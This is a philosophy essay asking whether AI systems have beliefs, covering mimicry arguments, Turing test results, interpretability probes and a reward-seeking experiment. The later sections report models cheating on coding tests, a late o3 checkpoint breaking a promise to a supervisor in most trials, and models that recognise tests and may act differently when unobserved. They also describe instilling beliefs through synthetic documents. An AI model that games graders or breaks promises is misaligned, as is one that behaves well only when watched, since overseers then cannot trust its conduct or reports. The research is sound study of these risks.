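Suppose that people who mean to greet you say "hello" nine times in ten, and people who don't mean to greet you say it one time in a hundred. Hearing "hello" from a stranger then multiplies the odds that she means to greet you by 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. A toy that says "hello" whenever a child switches it on does so whether or not it means to greet you. Both probabilities are 1, so hearing the word multiplies the odds by 1 and is no evidence either way.

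The argument doesn't show that mimics lack F. A viceroy might be toxic to some birds, and an AI system might be conscious, but someone who thinks so needs further evidence. The argument also doesn't count against Kim's claim that belief supervenes on behaviour, because Schwitzgebel and Pober are discussing what we have reason to think when we don't know which theory of mind is correct. They stay neutral about whether a creature's mental states depend partly on its history, as Millikan and Dretske believe. But the argument does weaken one reading of Kim's phrase "we cannot withhold". If he meant that we would have no good reason to withhold beliefs from a creature that behaves like us, he may be wrong, because knowing that someone built it to give the impression of having beliefs might be a good reason.

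The argument can be extended from consciousness to belief, because the definition of mimicry doesn't restrict F to conscious states. In the example of the toy, F is an intention, and Schwitzgebel and Pober also apply the argument to a chatbot's apparent knowledge of a state capital. But the argument has less force when the behaviour would be hard to produce without F. It is easy to put a smile on a rubber face without any happiness, but much harder to build something that can find its way round a strange city, change its route when a bridge is closed and explain the detour afterwards, unless some part of it keeps track of where things are.

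Schwitzgebel and Pober make a similar point about memory: the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. They add that a mimic could fool a godlike observer only by acquiring the feature it mimics. An exact behavioural duplicate of Frank would have to satisfy such an observer, since it would match him in every test anyone could think of. If having beliefs means having states that do a certain job, the builders would have strong reason to supply such states. The look-up machine suggests that they might in principle do without them, but nobody could build such a machine. They would have no similar reason to supply qualia as Kim understands them, because he thinks the intrinsic feel of an experience makes no difference to behaviour.

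Whether the signs of belief can be present without belief also depends on what belief is. A strict behaviourist thinks that a robot with all of Frank's dispositions has his beliefs, so mimicry can only make her doubt whether a robot that has passed some tests has all those dispositions. A functionalist has a reason to look inside the robot. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness should doubt that the robot has beliefs as much as she doubts that it has feelings.

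*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) rejects this caution. It argues that we can't observe other people's consciousness directly either, and that we are confident of it because of how they behave and respond to us. If we suspend judgement about a perfect mimic, then to be consistent we must also suspend it about one another. Treating the mimic differently from people would have to depend on something outside the interaction, which the paper takes to mean a metaphysical commitment. But knowing where something came from isn't a metaphysical commitment. A bank clerk who saw a note come off a forger's press has an excellent reason to refuse it, even if she can't tell it from a real one. Nobody built Frank to make others think he had a mind, and as far as we know, the same is true of everyone else we meet.

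Some robots are not mimics, though. Schwitzgebel and Pober expect that an alien civilisation's robotic probes would be designed to explore and to repair themselves, not to please an audience by resembling someone. They also say the mimicry argument would no longer apply to systems we trained mainly by rewarding success in the world. Harry is a mimic by design, since Lycan describes him as an expert human simulator. Robby is a mixed case. John built him to find things underground, and Robby digs where he does because the compound is there. His digging is therefore fairly good evidence of what he believes is down there, if he believes anything. But when he says he loves mining, he may just be using a phrase someone gave him because people like to hear it.

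## Language models and behavioural tests for belief

Nobody has built a robot like Frank's, but language models already do part of what it does. People often can't tell a model's conversation from a human being's, although the model's internal processes are very unlike a brain's. Researchers can also record and alter a model's inner states while it works, which nobody can do with Newcomers or Martians. Language models are only a partial test, because a system that takes in and produces text isn't a behavioural duplicate of anyone who can walk.

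A language model is a neural network, a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple calculations. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that developers first adjust the billions of numbers, or weights, used in these calculations until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. They then train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies. To write a reply, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text so far and repeats. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from this training that the model only predicts tokens, because the task that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. Natural selection, for example, favoured brains that helped people have children, but people also use their brains to do algebra.

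### Passing a five-minute Turing test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran five-minute Turing tests in which interrogators talked to a person and a machine at the same time. The players were 126 psychology students and 158 paid workers from the website Prolific, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. Jones and Bergen instructed every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background information. They also gave some models the persona of an introverted nineteen-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and doesn't know much about the world. For comparison, they included ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist.

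The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the person.

| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

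ELIZA's low score shows that interrogators weren't just guessing. They still judged it to be human in nearly a quarter of its games, partly because some of them didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

A later test in Finnish had a similar result. According to *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With only 36 games, the result is also consistent with judges being right twice as often as they are wrong, so it is much weaker evidence than Jones and Bergen's.

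GPT-4.5's 73 per cent win rate is evidence that it did not behave exactly like the people it played against. If two witnesses behaved exactly alike, interrogators could only guess, and each witness would be judged human half the time. Interrogators noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and the human players and took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

Most interrogators also didn't probe very hard. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. A behavioural duplicate of a person would have to respond as that person would to such remarks, and to a week of conversation, a smell of burning and a year of French lessons. The models didn't match any particular person either, since the same weights that produced the shy nineteen-year-old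 would produce a retired judge if given different instructions.

### Whether a language model is a look-up machine

Shieber's reasoning about storage shows that no existing language model is literally Block's look-up machine. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights. At sixteen bits each, they hold about 6.5 trillion bits. On Shieber's assumptions of five bits of information per word and at least one stored bit for each possibility, that isn't enough to cover every remark of nine words:

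2^(5 × 9) = 2⁴⁵ ≈ 35 trillion.

A model could still rely on a smaller store of memorised text and some tricks for stitching it together. Millière and Buckner report that models memorise some passages word for word, but have a limited capacity for this and also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A more careful sceptic says that models succeed only on problems similar to those in their training data. There is some evidence for this, since small changes in the wording of a task can make performance collapse. But some models have learned more general rules. In one experiment, researchers trained models only on sentences whose subject and verb were adjacent, and the models still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words separated them. In another, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as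 it processes a text. The model then made more agreement mistakes, so it must have been using that information.

Some evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the board position from the network's activations. When they changed the activations so that a square seemed to hold the other player's piece, the network predicted moves that would be legal in the altered position.

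In Othello-GPT, a state that stands for one square affects many different predictions in suitable ways, whereas each entry in Block's machine serves only one conversation, and altering it changes nothing in any other. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson also complained that the machine's later states don't develop out of earlier ones. This complaint doesn't apply to a language model, because although its weights stay the same throughout a conversation, it computes its later activations partly from earlier ones.

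Further work suggests, however, that Othello-GPT relies on a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict, and nobody has found signs that it plays out possible moves in advance. It is also much simpler than a chatbot, and tracking a square on a board is at most part of what makes a state a belief. So these findings refute the comparison with the look-up machine, but they don't establish that language models believe anything.

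### Behaviour that fits a single belief

Interpretationists don't need to examine a system's internal workings to tell what it believes and desires. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman define interpretationism as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), Smolin and Wilder quote this definition and test whether language models satisfy something like it.

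One of their tasks concerns screening for kidney disease. They gave models the records of 500 patients and asked sixteen questions about each one. Three asked how likely it was that the patient had the disease. The others asked for decisions, such as whether to test the patient, sometimes specifying how bad it would be to miss a case or offering a bet on the outcome. Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number z for each patient, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, could predict all the answers. For each yes-or-no decision they used the formula

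log-odds of choosing yes = a + b × log-odds of z,

where a and b depend on the question but not on the patient, and b is positive. They did the same with transcripts of the party game Werewolf, where players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf, and with forecasts of social science experiments.

For the most capable models, predictions from z put two cases in the right order between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding a second number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions often changed when the same choice was presented as a bet instead of a medical rule.

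However, the decisions alone don't determine what a model believes, for the same reason that taking an umbrella doesn't distinguish A from B. Suppose we describe the model as giving illness a third of the odds in every case and minding a missed case three times as much. The formula then predicts the same decisions, because the change in a cancels the change in z. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the probability a model states is, on average, what it believes. This seems reasonable for the strongest model whose thresholds they illustrate, GPT-5.6 Terra, since it also acts at roughly the probabilities the instructions specify. The other description is possible but strained, like B, because it requires the model to exaggerate the odds when asked and to misapply every instruction by the same factor.

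According to Millière and Buckner, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that chatbots have beliefs and intentions, because we are right to say that they answer questions, and nothing could answer questions without a whole network of such attitudes. A critic can reply as Byrne's politician did to the Newcomers, by asking whether chatbots really answer anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, rely on the more specific observation that models can apparently invent a name for something new, such as part of a picture they have drawn with typed characters. The name can't get its reference from the training text, so perhaps the model intends it to refer to that part. They think interpretationism could explain how a model has such an intention without requiring a particular inner state to correspond to it.

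### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), look at inner states instead. They argue that language models satisfy the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representing the world, but leave open whether models' dispositions to act are stable enough for belief and desire. They also point out that we have seen much less of models' behaviour than of people's, but have complete access to models' inner workings, which we lack for people.

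That access is useful only if we know what to look for. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that an inner state is like a belief to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- Accuracy: it tracks the truth where we would expect the model to know the truth.
- Coherence: it fits together logically with the model's other states of the same kind.
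- Uniformity: the same method of decoding it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model actually relies on it to produce its output.

The usual method of decoding is a probe, a second, simpler program that takes only the model's activations as input. Researchers train it on the activations for statements they have marked as true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", then test whether it can classify new ones. Levinstein and Herrmann found that some probes did worse than chance on statements with "not" added. Those probes had apparently learned to recognise something that usually accompanies truth, such as being the sort of sentence found on Wikipedia.

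Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe more recent probes that handle negation, but think a deeper problem remains. A state could meet all four conditions and still be an acceptance, which a system relies on for the purpose at hand without believing it. A commander who gives orders as if the enemy held the hill accepts that it does, but only a change in the stakes or the evidence would show whether he believes it. Friedman and Duede conclude that research on models should start from behaviour in many different contexts.

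A functionalist can agree with most of this. If beliefs are states that play a certain role, a probe may find a candidate, but only observing what that state does in varied circumstances will show whether it plays the role. Friedman and Duede also think it counts against models that truth seems to involve two patterns in their activations, one of which depends on whether a sentence is negative. This should trouble Kim less, because his view doesn't require the realizer to take any particular form.

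In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) set researchers the goal of "thought logging", or recording all of a system's relevant beliefs, desires and subjective probabilities over time. With a reliable log, we could tell whether a system was like A or like B. But to build one, we would first need a way to tell which inner states are probabilities and which are desires.

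The answer may also depend on the system built around the model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with stored plans and observations written in English. It argues that these stored sentences play the roles that common sense gives to beliefs and desires. A functionalist who defines belief by the detailed workings of human psychology may disagree, because the agents are organised so differently from us.

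### Quasi-beliefs and sceptics

Chalmers has also proposed a way to discuss these systems without first settling whether they have beliefs. He says a system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if its behaviour makes it interpretable as believing that it is raining. His *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that the things we talk to have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon's reply, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), quotes him as saying that most philosophers don't think being interpretable in this way is enough for belief. If we use one scheme of interpretation for everyone, quasi-beliefs supervene on behaviour by definition. Kim needs beliefs to supervene on behaviour too, and defining quasi-beliefs doesn't show that they do.

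Some sceptics think that language models have no beliefs. *AI and World Models* (2026) calls the tendency to attribute beliefs to them an instinctive mistake, and accepts a model's statement that it has no awareness or intentions. But developers train models in how to talk about themselves, so the mimicry argument applies to this denial as much as it would to a claim to have awareness or intentions, and the denial is no better evidence.

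Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words have literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions, and that models can't plausibly have them. Lederman and Mahowald reason in the opposite direction, from the apparent meaning of a newly invented name to the intention behind it. Someone who starts from either conclusion won't be persuaded by the argument for the other.

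A more practical doubt is whether a model's beliefs are stable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that models often respond to a description of a situation by playing a role. If a user writes that it is 1850, and the model then says that nobody has invented the telephone, its beliefs may have changed or it may be playing a role. An actor playing Galileo's jailer doesn't come to believe that the sun goes round the earth, and we can check this by talking to him after the play. With a model, it isn't obvious which conversations are free of role-play.

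### Giving a model a belief to find out what it wants

Much of a chatbot's later training works by reward. An automatic grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose a model writes the code its users want, and the grader rewards exactly that code. The model may be trying to help the users or to please the grader, and its behaviour fits both descriptions equally well. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to distinguish these two aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They control what the model believes, so that its behaviour can show which aim it is pursuing.

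The researchers trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treated some claim as true, for example that graders prefer list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) to ordinary loops. They kept the claim out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or realise it was being tested. The documents described what people and graders preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

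One such belief isn't enough to tell what the model wants. If the model starts writing comprehensions, it may want to please the grader, or it may want to please users and have inferred that users like whatever graders like. In early trials, for example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must favour them too, and began to write them.

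The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. Their measure is

gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy.

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. In other versions, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law replaced the users.

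The full paper, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes two checks on the method. In one, the researchers trained three versions of an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and the leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, which the researchers attribute mainly to how that version was trained. In the other check, they used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had taught through rewards to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, but only from 2 to 15 for a second model, Kimi K2.5.

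They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse |
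|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

These results make it much harder to explain the late version's behaviour by saying that it simply wants to do what its developers want. A model with that desire should have kept its promise more often when it learned that the leadership demanded honesty, but this one kept it less often. The experiment also found some of what a functionalist looks for in a belief. The documents gave the model information but no instructions, and the information's effect on the model's actions depended on what it seemed to be pursuing.

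The experiment reduces the ambiguity between belief and desire but does not remove it. How much an instilled belief changes a model's behaviour depends on how firmly the model holds the belief and how much it cares about the subject. The early version's small gap might mean that it cared less about the grader or had absorbed the documents less well. Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations of the second kind and found none adequate. They also found that, on tests of coding style, the gaps between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little over the training run. This counts against a general improvement in learning from documents, but it is harder to rule out that late versions became better at recalling facts about graders in particular. In one published example, a late version recalled the grader's preference but not the leadership's. Such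 a model might want to please the leadership and wrongly infer that the leadership agreed with the grader.

The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. But these two models would probably not be behavioural duplicates, because if they learned that no grader could ever affect them again, only the first would have a reason to keep trying to please one.

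### Tests and the full set of dispositions

Kim's claim is about everything a creature would do in any circumstances, and tests reveal only some of that. The problem is worse when the subject can recognise a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another called the stated preference a trap. A model may behave well in every test and differently when it is confident that nobody is checking. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help much, because we want to know how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

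None of this counts against supervenience, since a model that behaves worse unobserved isn't a behavioural duplicate of one that doesn't. But the experiment with invented documents raises the question of which dispositions behavioural duplicates must share. Suppose two models give the same answers to every prompt and differ only in how they would behave after training on the documents. If training is like French lessons, their responses to it belong in the comparison, and the models aren't duplicates. If it is more like putting a probe into Byrne's brain, because it changes the weights directly, those responses should be left out. The models are then duplicates that may want different things, so Kim's claim may be false. Training resembles both, since it gives the model something to read, as lessons do, but the model doesn't take it in the way it takes in a conversation.

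Before comparing dispositions, we also have to decide what has them. The same weights can run thousands of conversations at once, with different personas and different information. Chalmers thinks that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers other candidates, including the model while it has a particular persona. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. A model may therefore suspect one player of being the werewolf in one conversation and a different player in another. Whether this is a disagreement between two believers depends on whether beliefs belong to conversations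 or to the weights. If they belong to the weights, there is only one believer, and its opinion about a player may be only a tendency to reach different conclusions on different occasions.
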